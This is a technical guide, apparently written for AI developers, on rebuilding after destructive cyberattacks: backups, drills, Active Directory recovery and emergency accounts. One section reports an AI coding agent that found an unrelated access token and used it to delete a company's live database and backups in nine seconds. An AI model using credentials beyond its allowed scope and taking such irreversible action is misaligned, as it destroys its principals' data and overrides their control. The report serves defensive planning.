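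Fenix24 has an interest in these results because it sells breach recovery and a product that maps which servers a company must restore first, and its study advises companies to map their dependencies. Its clients are also not typical, because a company that can recover alone has less reason to hire it. Mascellino quotes an outside security specialist, Jason Soroko, who makes a similar point but still thinks companies should test for the failures the study found. The denominator is also unclear, because there were 800 clients but only 500 recoveries, and some clients may never have been attacked. Even if only 500 were, four successes would be less than 1 percent. The exact percentages may not apply to an AI developer, but a target of one or two days for rebuilding a whole company looks unrealistic without unusual preparation.

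A survey by Veeam, which sells backup software, supports this. Petri's *Most Organizations Fail to Fully Recover After Ransomware Attacks* reports that nearly 90 percent of the security leaders surveyed were confident of recovering quickly, but only about 28 percent of organisations fully recovered their data.

### The risk of recovering too fast

A company under pressure to meet its rebuild-time target may reconnect its systems before they are safe. In *Businesses are putting themselves at risk of cyberattacks — by recovering too fast*, Hale (2026) reported in November on a study that warned of this.

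According to NIST, an intruder usually leaves several hidden ways back in, such as a forgotten administrator account, a management tool with software on every machine, or a component that issues login certificates. If the recovery team restores the directory but misses one of these, the intruder can take control of the new system. NIST therefore advises that, before the main recovery work starts, investigators should have a basic idea of what the intruder was after and high confidence that they understand how the intruder kept access. It accepts that a deadline may force a company to go ahead knowing less.

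NIST also warns that an early recovery can alert the intruder, who may then change tactics. This matters less in a destructive attack than in espionage, because the intruder already knows that the victim has noticed. Hidden ways back into the network matter equally in both cases. For example, Saudi Aramco's attackers may still have had access after the company restored its network in 2012.

The 2023 attack on the British Library shows how hard it is to know when an intruder has gone. According to the Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), its monitoring system blocked suspicious activity just after midnight on 26 October. Staff scanned for vulnerabilities, studied the activity logs and found nothing obviously malicious. They reset the account's password and unblocked it later that day. On the morning of 28 October, a staff member could not access the network because the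 ransomware group Rhysida had encrypted or destroyed much of the Library's server infrastructure. The Library now believes the first intrusion was reconnaissance, and it recommends an in-depth security review after even the smallest sign of intrusion.

Eviction should therefore end when investigators have met agreed criteria, even if that takes longer than planned. A developer can still save time by rebuilding in an isolated recovery environment while the investigation continues. In the worked example, the workstations, identity system and keys take 72 hours together, the same as the eviction. Doing both at once would cut the recovery from 300 hours to 228. If investigators then found that the intruder had tampered with the copy of the directory, engineers would have to redo identity and keys. That would add 60 hours, for a total of 288, which is still 12 hours less than if the developer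 had waited to rebuild.

### Copies with nowhere to go

The British Library had secure copies of all its digital collections, but it could not use them for months because Rhysida had also destroyed servers to hinder recovery, leaving no safe infrastructure to restore the data to. The Library did not confirm until December, more than a month after the attack, that it had found usable backups. It began rebuilding its infrastructure that month on equipment it had approved and bought before the attack, without which the rebuild would presumably have taken longer. In March 2024, it expected to finish the rebuild in mid-April, five and a half months after the attack, and only then to start restoring systems and data in phases.

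Old software caused much of the delay. The Library could not restore its main library management system in its earlier form, and other programs had to be updated or modified before they would run on the secure servers. A searchable catalogue returned on 15 January, eleven weeks after the attack, but readers still could not use many electronic collections. By contrast, the cloud systems for finance and payroll kept working throughout.

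Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) calls the British Library's recovery a multi-year programme that cost more than ten times the original ransom demand. Databarracks sells recovery services, but the Library's own account supports the long timescale. It planned an 18-month renewal from December 2023, and its later *Cyber-attack recovery update* says the Library is still working to restore full functionality.

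A frontier developer has newer systems and more money than a 50-year-old public institution, so its rebuild is unlikely to take years. It could still run into the same problem on a smaller scale. A checkpoint may load only with the version of the training software that wrote it, and that version may not run on a cluster rebuilt with current security updates. The developer also needs clean storage for the data, 2.7 petabytes in the worked example, because the old disks are set aside for investigators. A plan that relies on reusing the company's own storage on the first day probably leaves out a step.

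### Testing the targets

Drills show whether the hours in a plan are realistic. The cheapest kind is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. It can reveal that two teams are counting on the same engineer, that nobody has authority to shut down the cluster, or that the emergency phone list is on the company network. NIST suggests that one member of each team play the attacker and introduce obstacles. But a tabletop exercise cannot show whether a backup is readable, and it relies on the participants' guesses about timing, such as 24 hours to restore the identity system, without testing them.

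Engineers can test a backup by restoring a sample of it. They decrypt some files and load them on a separate machine, which checks the data, the keys and the software. Timing the restore also lets them estimate how long a full one would take. If 1 percent of the data in the example takes 36 minutes, all of it should take 60 hours. This estimate could be badly wrong, because a small restore does not use the full capacity of the network or storage, and in a real recovery many teams would be copying data at once. A sample might also miss damage in the rest of the backup.

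In a full rebuild from nothing, engineers receive only the offline copies and new or wiped machines, with no access to the working identity system. This is the only drill that would reliably expose circular dependencies, because the rebuild fails if it relies on any of the company's live systems. It is also expensive, and a developer is unlikely to stop its main cluster for a week to practise. It could instead rebuild a small section, or set up each new cluster from the offline copies before putting it to work. Rebuilding a small section would still miss faults that appear only when thousands of processors run together, which belong to the steps for restarting a cluster. The drill also has no intruder to remove, so the 72 hours for eviction in the example would remain an estimate even if the rebuild went perfectly.

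Swanson and colleagues match the drill to the system's importance. Low-impact systems need only a tabletop exercise. Moderate-impact systems need a functional exercise, where staff carry out their duties in a simulated emergency and recover something from backup. High-impact systems need a full-scale exercise that includes moving to the alternate site and recovering the system completely to a known state. A frontier developer's identity system and main cluster belong in the last group. Under the guide, each organisation decides how often to hold drills, although the sample policy requires a test every year.

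A tabletop exercise takes an afternoon and can uncover confusion over who decides what. Fenix24, according to Mascellino, treats simulations as no better than untested plans, which goes too far. NIST's recovery guide more usefully recommends both exercises and live tests. It advises running the tests even though they disrupt work, since a fault is easier to fix in a drill than during an attack. According to Compare the Cloud, Veeam's survey linked validated recovery testing to better outcomes after ransomware. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies probably test more and recover better for other reasons too.

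The British Library's managers invoked their crisis plan within two hours of the first report, and the crisis team met by WhatsApp video because email was down. The plan worked in some respects, but the Library concluded that organisations should regularly practise for losing all their systems at once, as well as individual ones. Many drills assume that one system is down and everything around it still works, which is rarely true after a wiper attack.

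## Keeping backups that an intruder with administrator rights cannot delete

Planners preparing backups for a destructive attack should assume that the intruder already controls the company's most powerful account. Stryker's attackers reportedly created a Global Administrator account, and an account like that can usually delete backups. Planners therefore have to work out who could delete each copy and how soon the deletion would be final.

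Criminals already attack backups. InternetUA's *Групи-вимагачі дедалі частіше атакують резервні копії даних* (2026) ("Ransomware groups increasingly attack backups") describes a warning about the Gunra ransomware that CISA and the FBI issued in August. In one confirmed case, the attackers used a single set of stolen credentials to delete backups at both an organisation's main data centre and its disaster-recovery site. The article relays material sponsored by Kaseya, which has a commercial interest in backups, but it attributes the Gunra case to the agencies. Palmer's *Emerging Ransomware Gang Uses Backup Destruction Threats* (2026) reported in September that a new gang, n0n, was threatening to destroy the backup systems of victims who refused to pay, though a ransom note doesn't prove that the gang can do it.

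Keeping backups on tape in a locked room is the strongest defence, but it can add days or weeks to a restore, while the weakest defences add almost no time.

### Separate credentials and separate accounts

The cheapest defence is to give the backup system its own logins, outside the company's main identity system, so that an intruder who takes over Active Directory doesn't also get the backups. Almost all of Fenix24's clients had skipped this step. Separate logins don't slow a restore, but they fail as soon as the intruder finds the backup administrator's password. An intruder who can record screens, as GigaWiper's operators can, may only have to wait for the administrator to log in.

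Keeping backups in a separate cloud account is a stronger barrier, because even the most privileged user of one account has no rights in another unless somebody grants them. Code Spaces, a company that hosted source code, seems to have had no such barrier. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's last notice to customers.

On 17 June 2014 a flood of traffic hit Code Spaces' servers, and staff discovered that an intruder was also inside the company's Amazon control panel and wanted a large fee to stop. Staff changed the passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins, noticed the attempt and began deleting things. By the time the company regained the panel, the intruder had removed every disk snapshot, every storage bucket and every machine image, along with some of the live disks and machines. The episode took 12 hours. Code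 Spaces listed "offsite backups" among its losses, which presumably means copies in another location that the intruder could delete from the same panel.

The intruder did the damage through the control panel and never logged in to the machines, because the company's private keys stayed safe. Some customers' code survived on live disks even though all its backups were gone. Code Spaces closed, citing the cost of the incident, the refunds it expected to pay and its lost credibility. It might have lost less if staff had copied the data to another account before they challenged the intruder.

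A separate backup account is still vulnerable, because large companies usually govern all their accounts from one management account. AWS warns that an intruder with root access (the owner's login, which has full control) to the management account or the backup account can cut the company off from its backups, even if the backups still exist. Restoring across accounts is otherwise quick, because the data stays on one provider's network and staff only have to grant access to it.

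### Delayed deletion and the PocketOS database

With delayed deletion, the storage system hides deleted data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. If the delay covers every way of deleting data, staff can undo a deletion in minutes, which is faster than any other recovery method.

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups stored with it. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database's storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The newest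 other copy PocketOS could find was three months old, so the company restored that, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's own version of events supports the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a deletion in Railway's web dashboard waited 48 hours, while the same deletion through its programming interface ran immediately. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but it could do anything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower kind of token, while Abdelwahab says it did but admits that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious.

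Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and the volume's own backups may have been hidden from the customer rather than deleted. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to its programming interface too. It could have done so sooner, because another customer had lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April. A Railway employee replied in that customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

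PocketOS is not an isolated case. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, although a count without a total can't show how common the problem is. An agent with an overly broad token isn't looking for the backups, but it is otherwise about as dangerous as an intruder who has stolen the token, and the same defences work against both.

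An administrator who can shorten the waiting period can defeat delayed deletion. It also fails if nobody cancels the deletion before the period ends. A 48-hour period that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening. In the earlier example of a full recovery, evicting the intruder took 72 hours, so a developer that waited until then to cancel the deletion would be a day late. A 30-day period would be much safer and costs only the extra storage.

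### Approval by several people

A company can require several people to agree before anyone deletes a backup or changes the rules that protect it. It can also let a group of trusted people approve reopening the backups after it has lost control of its account.

AWS offers multi-party approval for what it calls a logically air-gapped vault, a backup store that remains connected to the network but sits in accounts that AWS owns. AWS's *Amazon Backup adds new Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes the steps. The company opens a new recovery account and sends a request that names the vault. The approvers review the request in a separate portal. Once enough of them agree, the service shares the vault with the new account, and engineers can start restoring while the intruder still controls the old account. The new account can be outside the company's existing organisation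 at AWS. Without this arrangement, the company would first have to regain its accounts through AWS Support.

The approvers are the weak point. AWS requires customers to activate its login service, IAM Identity Center, before they can create an approval team. An intruder who controls that service might be able to impersonate enough approvers, so the approvers' login service should be separate from the one staff use every day. Intruders can also trick approvers, or attack on a holiday when they are hard to reach. Finding the approvers is the main thing that slows a restore, probably by a few hours at worst.

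### Write-once storage

Companies can make immutable copies with write-once storage. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes how this works in Amazon's storage service. When a program saves a file, the service records a retain-until date with it. The program can choose the date, or the service can calculate it from a default retention period, such as 90 days, set on the bucket (the named container that holds the files). The lock protects that version of the file, so if a user saves a new file under the same name, the service still keeps the locked version.

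If someone sends an ordinary delete request for a locked file, the service reports success and adds a marker that hides the file from normal view, but the locked version remains. Staff in a crisis could easily conclude that their backups are gone, so the recovery plan should explain how to list hidden versions.

How much protection the lock gives depends on its mode. In governance mode, most users can't delete a locked file, but a user with a special permission can override the lock, and AWS's web console sends the override automatically. An intruder who controls the highest-level account has that permission or can grant it, so governance mode gives almost no protection against one. In compliance mode, no user, including the root user, can delete the file, shorten the lock period or change the mode, though users can lengthen the period. AWS also offers a legal hold, which has no end date,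 but it won't stop an administrator on its own because any user with the right permission can remove it.

A variable retention period works well against an intruder who is willing to wait. The company switches on an "event hold" with a duration of, say, 90 days, and the retain-until date stays 90 days away until someone releases the hold. Reducing the duration cannot bring the date closer. In compliance mode, an intruder who released every hold would still have to wait 90 days to delete anything, which gives the company that long to notice.

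Restoring from write-once storage is as fast as restoring from ordinary cloud storage, but nobody can delete a copy made by mistake either. At two cents per gigabyte a month, 2.7 petabytes locked by accident for a year would cost about $650,000. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

#### What can still go wrong with a locked copy

A lock preserves an encrypted backup file, but an intruder who destroys the encryption key makes every backup that depends on it unreadable. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, these vaults use a key owned by AWS unless the customer chooses to manage one. This default should keep the key out of reach of the customer's administrators. Customers who want their own key can hold it in a separate key account. A developer that encrypts files itself before uploading them can also keep the key on paper in two safes, which is probably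 the cheapest offline copy a company can make because keys are so small.

According to AWS, the only way to delete a file stored in compliance mode before its retention period ends is to close the account. To guard against this, a developer can keep its backups in an account that holds nothing else and lock the root login in a safe. An air-gapped vault should also help, because AWS keeps the vault's contents in accounts that AWS owns.

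Clock tampering is mainly a risk for companies that run their own storage machines. The machine compares each retain-until date with its clock, so an intruder who sets the clock past that date can make the lock expire. The machine therefore needs a clock that administrators can't adjust and that ignores sudden jumps in the network's time signal. In a cloud service, the provider runs the clock and a customer's administrators can't change it.

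It is harder to rule out deletion by the provider's own staff. A reply on AWS's question forum, *are objects under compliance mode with retention period deletable*, argues that AWS engineers cannot alter locked files because privacy policy bars them from customers' data. A policy is weaker than a technical barrier, and it would not prevent a mistake like the one by Google's operators that deleted UniSuper's private cloud.

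An intruder who can't delete existing backups may still be able to weaken the protection on new ones. A retention period set by the program writing a backup overrides the bucket's default, so a tampered backup job could lock each new copy for only one day. If nobody noticed for 90 days, the locks on all the properly protected copies would have expired. Somebody outside the backup team should regularly check the retention dates on new copies.

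In *Baseline Security Controls*, the American research organisation RAND recommends that AI developers include "an immutable backup storage system" at the design stage to keep all stored objects unchangeable, "especially log data". RAND gives tampering, including data poisoning, as the reason and doesn't mention recovery from a wipe. It lists the measure only for computers on a company's own premises and has no equivalent for the cloud, although Code Spaces shows that cloud customers need it at least as much. The recommendation is sound but too brief to rely on, because a company could satisfy it with governance mode and still lose everything to an intruder with administrator rights.

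### A second provider

A copy held by a second provider can survive an account closure, a staff mistake or a billing dispute at the first. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway regained access ten minutes after finding the cause, but its disks, machines and network connections each needed separate recovery, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

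Railway also had machines at Amazon and in its own data centres. These kept running, but customers could no longer reach them once the stored network routes expired, because the system that supplied new routes was at Google. A backup copy at a second provider is likewise useful only if staff can find it, log in to it and decrypt it while the first provider is unavailable.

UniSuper is the usual example of a customer saved by a second provider. Its online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* quotes a statement that the recovery covered hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications.

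That statement credited the recovery to backups at another provider, whereas Google Cloud credited it to backups in its own storage and third-party backup software. Both could be right if the other provider supplied the software, or if UniSuper had copies in both places. According to Google, the backups in its storage survived because the deletion removed only one private cloud in the customer's account. Closing the whole account might have destroyed them. The incident is therefore good evidence for keeping backups outside the system they protect, but weaker evidence for using a second provider.

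Shared credentials can undo the protection of a second provider, as they did with the second site in the Gunra case. If one administrator's laptop holds logins for both providers, an intruder who controls that laptop can get into both. How much a second provider slows recovery depends on the connection between the two companies. The 2.7 petabytes in the recovery example would take 60 hours to transfer at 100 gigabits per second and 25 days at 10.

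### Disconnected disks and tapes

An intruder cannot remotely delete a backup tape stored on a shelf. Maersk's directory survived because a power cut happened to disconnect one server, and a company can get the same protection by disconnecting backups deliberately. A backup is exposed while staff are writing it, so they should rotate at least two sets and never connect more than one at a time. Tapes in a robotic library are still exposed, because an intruder who controls the library's software can make it load a tape and overwrite it.

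Offline copies mostly fail through neglect or accident. Staff stop rotating the tapes, a fire destroys the room, or nobody can find a drive that reads the old format. An intruder can also corrupt the data before staff copy it to tape.

Tapes and disks are usually the slowest copies to restore, because staff have to fetch them, connect them to clean machines and read them. A tape drive that reads 400 megabytes a second, about the speed of recent drives, would take 78 days to read 2.7 petabytes. Matching the 60-hour network transfer would require more than thirty drives working at once.

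The things a developer needs first are far smaller. The same drive could read a 500-gigabyte directory in about 20 minutes, and the final weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, in under an hour and a half. A developer could sensibly keep the identity system, keys, source code, research records and final weights offline, and most of the training data in write-once cloud storage. Checkpoints from a run in progress change too often to be kept only on tape. A thief could steal any extra copy of the weights, so the tapes need to be encrypted and kept in a guarded room.

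### Keeping copies for longer than the intruder stays

A backup that nobody can delete may still contain the intruder's software. *Хакеры проникли в украинскую компанию и выждали два месяца* ("Hackers got into a Ukrainian company and waited two months"; Antipov, October 2026) describes the attack on the grain logistics company that Sandworm wiped. Its primary source is *MythicRatatoskr* (2026), an investigation by the Slovak security company ESET that drew on its own monitoring data. ESET dates the first access to 16 July 2025 and the wiping to 17 September, 63 days later. The attackers erased files with SDelete, a standard Microsoft tool, which they distributed through Group Policy, the Active Directory feature that administrators use to manage many computers at once.

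Some of the 63 days may have been spent on a handover rather than waiting, since ESET concluded that another group, UAC-0099, broke in and then passed its access to Sandworm. ESET also found signs that a Linux version of the backdoor may exist, which would matter for training clusters, though Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed it. One case can't show how long such intruders usually stay. ESET probably has better evidence, since Cherepanov (2026) mentioned in the conference talk *Inside a Sandworm Attack* that the company investigated more than ten destructive Sandworm incidents in 2025 alone.

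Suppose a developer makes an image of each server every night, which is a copy of the whole machine, including its programs, and keeps each image for 30 days. If an intruder enters the network on day 0 and wipes it on day 60, the oldest image dates from day 30, so every image may contain a way for the intruder to get back in.

| Asset | Copies left on day 60 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server images | Days 30 to 59 | No clean image; staff reinstall from the vendors' software |
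| Identity system | Days 30 to 59 | No clean copy; staff can read names and permissions from an old one, but must check every account |
| Source code | Full history of changes, in write-once storage | Survives; engineers review every change since day 0 |
| Final weights from before day 0 | One offline copy | Survives |
| Training data and research records | Days 30 to 59 | Survive, except for files that the intruder altered or deleted before day 30 |
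| Security logs | Days 30 to 59 | The first 30 days of the intrusion are missing |

The developer has lost its clean machines but little of its data. Weights and text are much safer to reuse than a server image because they are not programs, although some checkpoint formats can contain code that runs when an engineer loads the file. Engineers can check for tampering if they recorded each file's fingerprint offline. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if the contents change.

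Unnoticed deletion is the main danger to the data. If the intruder deletes a folder of research records on day 10 and nobody notices, the last backup containing it expires around day 40, well before the wipe. Something similar happened to a Railway customer, mycal2, as recorded in the support thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*. The data had disappeared from the database before the oldest remaining backup was made, so every backup was an intact copy of an empty database. Railway eventually recovered the data another way.

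The missing logs may do as much harm as the missing images. Without them, investigators may be unable to tell when the intruder arrived, so the company won't know which copies are clean, even if it has some from before day 0. This is a good reason to follow RAND's advice about log data and to keep logs for at least a year.

Backups have to go back further than the intruder's stay, with extra time to cover the gaps between copies. Railway's *Backups* describes a typical tiered schedule that keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. Just before a new monthly copy is due, the oldest remaining copy may be only 59 days old. On this schedule, the developer in the example would have a clean copy on about 29 days out of 30. If the intruder stayed for 63 days, as in Ukraine, the developer would have one on about 26 days out of 30.

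To be sure of a clean copy, a company should therefore keep each backup for the longest intruder's stay it wants to cover, plus the interval between backups, plus the time it needs to respond. For a 60-day stay, monthly backups and two weeks to respond, that is 104 days. Keeping backups for a year is affordable for small, critical systems, since twelve monthly copies of a 500-gigabyte directory take up only six terabytes. When an attack begins, staff should also put legal holds on the oldest copies so that they don't expire during the investigation.

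Engineers can then combine a server image from before day 0 with data from day 59 and lose only a day of work. That image lacks two months of security updates and probably still has the weakness that let the intruder in. Engineers need to install the updates and fix the weakness in the isolated recovery environment before they reconnect the machine.

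## Rebuilding identity and administrative control

A developer may be unable to use even perfect backups, because servers, storage and key vaults check every login against the identity system. Engineers cannot log in if that system is gone, and if the intruder still has administrator rights on it, the intruder also controls every machine they reconnect to it. Maersk spent nine days restoring its identity system even with a surviving domain controller, and almost none of Fenix24's clients had planned for this work.

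Many large companies run Active Directory on their own servers alongside a cloud identity service that copies its list of users from Active Directory. Such a company can restore Active Directory from its own backups, but it does not own the cloud service's servers, so it can only repair its own settings there.

### Recovering an Active Directory forest

Active Directory groups a company's users and computers into domains, and a set of linked domains makes up a forest. Each domain has several domain controllers, which hold copies of the same database and pass changes to one another, so harmful changes on one can spread to the others. To recover safely, engineers restore a single controller in each domain, discard the others and build new ones from the restored copy.

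Engineers first have to choose a backup. Microsoft's guide *Active Directory Forest Recovery* says the best copy is usually one from a few days before the failure. A newer copy contains more useful data but is also more likely to contain the damage. This advice suits accidents better than attacks, since an intruder may have been inside for weeks, as in the Ukrainian case. Engineers can open several old copies and browse the accounts in them without starting a controller, which helps them find the last clean one.

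A backup can also be too old. Microsoft treats a backup as valid only for as long as the directory keeps records of deleted objects, usually 180 days. Engineers can still look up names and permissions in an older backup, but they should not count on starting a controller from it.

Restoring a domain controller from an old backup also restores its old passwords. Engineers need a domain administrator's password from the day of the backup and another for the controller's repair mode. Microsoft advises companies to keep the history of both in a safe place. A system state backup is meant only for the server it came from, which may be broken or held by investigators, so a company also needs full server backups that it can restore to different hardware.

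The recovery then goes roughly as follows, in a condensed version of the steps that Microsoft sets out:

1. Shut down every writable domain controller, so that none can pass bad data to the restored one.
2. Restore one controller in the forest's root domain with its network cable unplugged, and check the data. If it is damaged, start again from another backup.
3. Reset the passwords of all administrative accounts.
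4. Give the restored controller the special roles that only one controller can hold at a time, and delete the records of all the others.
5. Raise the counter that numbers new accounts by 100,000.
6. Reset the controller's own password twice, and do the same for an account called krbtgt.
7. Repeat the process in the other domains, parents before children. Join the restored controllers on a network that is still isolated and check that they copy changes correctly.
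8. Connect them to the company's network, back them up again and add more controllers.

Raising the counter keeps the restored directory from reusing account numbers issued after the backup. Suppose an employee joined after the backup and got access to a folder of model weights. The restored directory has no record of the employee, but the folder still lists the employee's account number. If the counter weren't raised, the directory could later assign that number to someone else, who could then open the folder.

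Active Directory lets users in with electronic tickets, which it protects with the password of an account called krbtgt. An intruder who has stolen this password can forge a ticket for any user, even after that user chooses a new password. Active Directory keeps the last two krbtgt passwords, so engineers have to reset the password twice to remove the stolen one.

Microsoft's *Reset the krbtgt password* tells administrators to wait ten hours between the two resets, because a ticket lasts that long by default. A recovery plan should allow for this wait. It presumably protects people who are already logged in, so it should matter less in an isolated forest with no users, but Microsoft makes no exception for that case. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice CM0050* adds that the reset invalidates the tickets of every application that depends on Active Directory,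 and warns of problems for non-Windows clients, which at an AI developer could include the Linux machines in the training cluster.

Some programs run under group managed service accounts, whose passwords Active Directory calculates from a master key in its database. An intruder who copied the database may be able to calculate those passwords too, so engineers have to create a new master key and then new accounts.

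Adding more controllers is quick if the restored one is a virtual machine. Microsoft explains that engineers can prepare it, shut it down and copy its virtual disk as many times as they need. Staff then have to re-enter whatever changed after the backup. If the backup is two months old, people hired since then have no accounts, and people who left in that time may have working accounts again. Staff should therefore keep a list of recent joiners and leavers with the offline copies.

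Microsoft's *AD Forest Recovery* describes full recovery as the last option in many cases and recommends rehearsing it regularly. Full recovery may be the only option after a wiper has destroyed every domain controller.

### Repairing a cloud identity service

A wiper on a company's network cannot destroy the servers behind Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, but an intruder with administrator rights can still delete accounts, change group memberships or weaken the rules for logging in. Administrators can normally restore a deleted user from a recycle bin for up to 30 days. However, an administrator can also delete the user permanently, which Microsoft calls a hard delete.

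Microsoft launched a backup service for Entra this year. It saves supported accounts and settings once a day, and no administrator can switch it off or alter the copies. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery Helps Organizations Restore Critical Identity Data* reports that Microsoft increased retention from five days to seven when the service left preview.

Staff first review a report comparing a backup with the present state, then restore everything or only certain items, such as the login rules. The service reverses changes to settings, recovers accounts from the recycle bin and moves accounts created since the backup into the bin. It cannot restore hard-deleted accounts because it never creates accounts. This is a serious gap, since an intruder who wants to cause lasting damage will choose permanent deletion. Microsoft suggests requiring extra login checks before any hard delete.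 The service also cannot repair accounts that come from the company's own Active Directory, so a company that uses both systems may have to finish the forest recovery first.

Microsoft estimates that a first comparison takes up to two and a half hours to load in the largest organisations, plus about 45 minutes to calculate 100,000 changes. Reversing 500,000 changes can take 30 hours. Only one job can run at a time, so a colleague's comparison report could hold up the recovery. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Low-Key Debut for Entra ID Backup and Recovery* (2026) found that everything worked in a test of the preview version. However, the recovery history gave only the number of restored objects, not a list of them, which would make the result harder to check after an attack.

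Seven days is too short for intruders as patient as those in Ukraine, and so is the 30-day version Microsoft was developing in September. A developer should therefore export its settings every week or so and keep the exports in write-once storage. Engineers could compare the exports with the live settings and use them to re-create anything the intruder had hard-deleted.

### Somewhere safe to work

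Before engineers can rebuild identity systems and regain administrative control, they need an isolated recovery environment with a few clean laptops and its own cloud accounts, which must have no link to the company's usual login service. Staff should log in with hardware keys, small devices that prove who they are, because malware that records the screen or keyboard cannot copy these keys.

The laptops used for recovery have to survive the attack. Stryker's attackers would presumably have wiped a recovery laptop too if the company had managed it through Intune. *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026) suggests keeping at least one recovery machine out of Intune. Perez also recommends at least two dedicated workstations for each critical administrative job, kept in a physically secure place and without an email program.

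Perez also recommends accepting administrators' logins only from machines that Intune has marked as compliant, and Intune cannot do this for a machine it does not manage. The spare laptop is therefore useful only with an account exempt from this rule. Someone also has to install its security updates by hand, or it will be a year out of date when the company needs it.

Staff should keep the recovery instructions (runbooks) and contact lists on paper and on these laptops. The lists need private phone numbers, and the account and contract numbers that a cloud provider's support desk will ask for. The company also needs a way to verify employees' identities, since an intruder could phone the recovery team and ask for a new password. If checking each person on a video call takes ten minutes, checking 3,000 employees will take 500 working hours, or 25 hours for a team of twenty. The engineers who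 rebuild the network should be checked first.

### Emergency accounts and how they fail

An emergency or "break-glass" account lets staff into the identity system when their normal administrator accounts do not work. Microsoft recommends at least two for Entra that have permanent Global Administrator rights and do not depend on any other login system. Staff should keep the accounts' hardware keys in fireproof safes in separate places and test the accounts at least every 90 days. Every login should set off an alert.

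Microsoft recommends these precautions because administrators can lose access in several ways. If they log in through a server on the company's premises, they can't log in when that server fails. If their second proof of identity arrives by phone, a mobile network outage can lock them all out at once. Some companies let administrators hold their powers for only a few hours at a time, with another administrator's approval. This is normally good practice, but if nobody has active powers and the company hasn't named any approvers, nobody can approve the first request.

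Emergency accounts can fail for similar reasons. An automatic clean-up may remove one because nobody has used it, or a new login rule may block it. Truesec's *How to Securely Manage Your Emergency Accounts in Microsoft Azure* reports that from October 2024, Microsoft required a second proof of identity for its main administration websites, without exceptions. Truesec had often found emergency accounts that relied on a long password alone, and anyone who missed the announcement could have discovered the problem during a crisis.

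On its page about emergency accounts, Microsoft tells companies to exempt them from any rule that could block a login. But in its advice on Intune after the Stryker attack, Microsoft (2026) told companies to "reduce or eliminate policy exclusions". A sensible compromise is to exempt only two emergency accounts and to investigate every use of them.

These accounts protect best against accidents. An intruder with Global Administrator rights can see them in the directory and may be able to disable or delete them. The developer would then have to prove to Microsoft support that it owns the directory, which could take days. The developer should find out in advance what evidence Microsoft would accept and keep it with the hardware keys.

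### Circular dependencies and the Facebook outage

Facebook's engineers struggled to reach their own equipment during the outage of 4 October 2021, even though it was an accident and the company did not have to rebuild anything. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to check the capacity of the network between its data centres during routine maintenance disconnected all of them. An auditing program should have stopped the command but had a bug.

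The disconnection then made Facebook's addresses disappear. Computers find a website by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. Facebook had set up its DNS servers to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, so they all withdrew at once, although they still worked. Many of the tools that engineers used to investigate outages also needed DNS, so they failed too. The separate network meant to give engineers a way in when the main one was down also failed.

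Facebook had to send people to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the company had made the routers difficult to modify even with physical access. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, put the outage at more than seven hours. Facebook concluded that the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is probably true for a company guarding model weights too, provided it has documented and practised how engineers get into the building.

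Buying tools from other companies would not have solved the problem. An employee told NBC News that staff couldn't "even access third-party tools" (CircleID, 2021), probably because the logins to those tools went through Facebook. An AI developer whose staff use a single company login (single sign-on) to open their password vault and chat service would likewise lose access to both if the login system failed.

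| What the team needs | What it may depend on | A way around |
|---|---|---|
| Password vault | The company login | A separate login with a hardware key, and the most important passwords on paper in a safe |
| Chat and phone calls | The company login or network | An outside service with its own accounts, which staff set up beforehand |
| Entry to the building | A badge server on the network | Door panels that store permissions, metal keys, or a guard with a printed list |
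| Remote control of servers | The network that has failed | A separate line from another telecoms company |
| The first domain controller's disk | Active Directory, which unlocks it | A controller without this feature |

The last row comes from Microsoft's forest guide, which warns against first restoring a controller whose disk encryption relies on Network Unlock. Unlocking the disk requires Active Directory, which can't run until the disk is unlocked. As for the doors, a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Facebook Is Down* (2021) says that badge panels are supposed to fall back on internal memory when the network fails. The commenter claimed to have installed many such systems, which is thin evidence, but a company can easily check by unplugging one panel from the network.

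### Credentials that an AI developer has to replace

An AI developer probably has far more accounts for programs than for people. Each training job, data pipeline and monitoring tool needs a workload identity, a login that a program uses on its own. Perez warns that most organisations do not watch the equivalent accounts in Entra, and recommends recording who created each one, what depends on it and when staff last changed its password. Perez would delete any account that nobody can explain.

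Without such a record, replacing these logins could take longer than restoring the directory. If a developer has 20,000 of them and each takes an engineer five minutes, fifty engineers working ten hours a day would need more than three days. If programs instead receive logins that expire after an hour, the stolen ones soon stop working, and engineers mainly have to secure the system that issues new ones.

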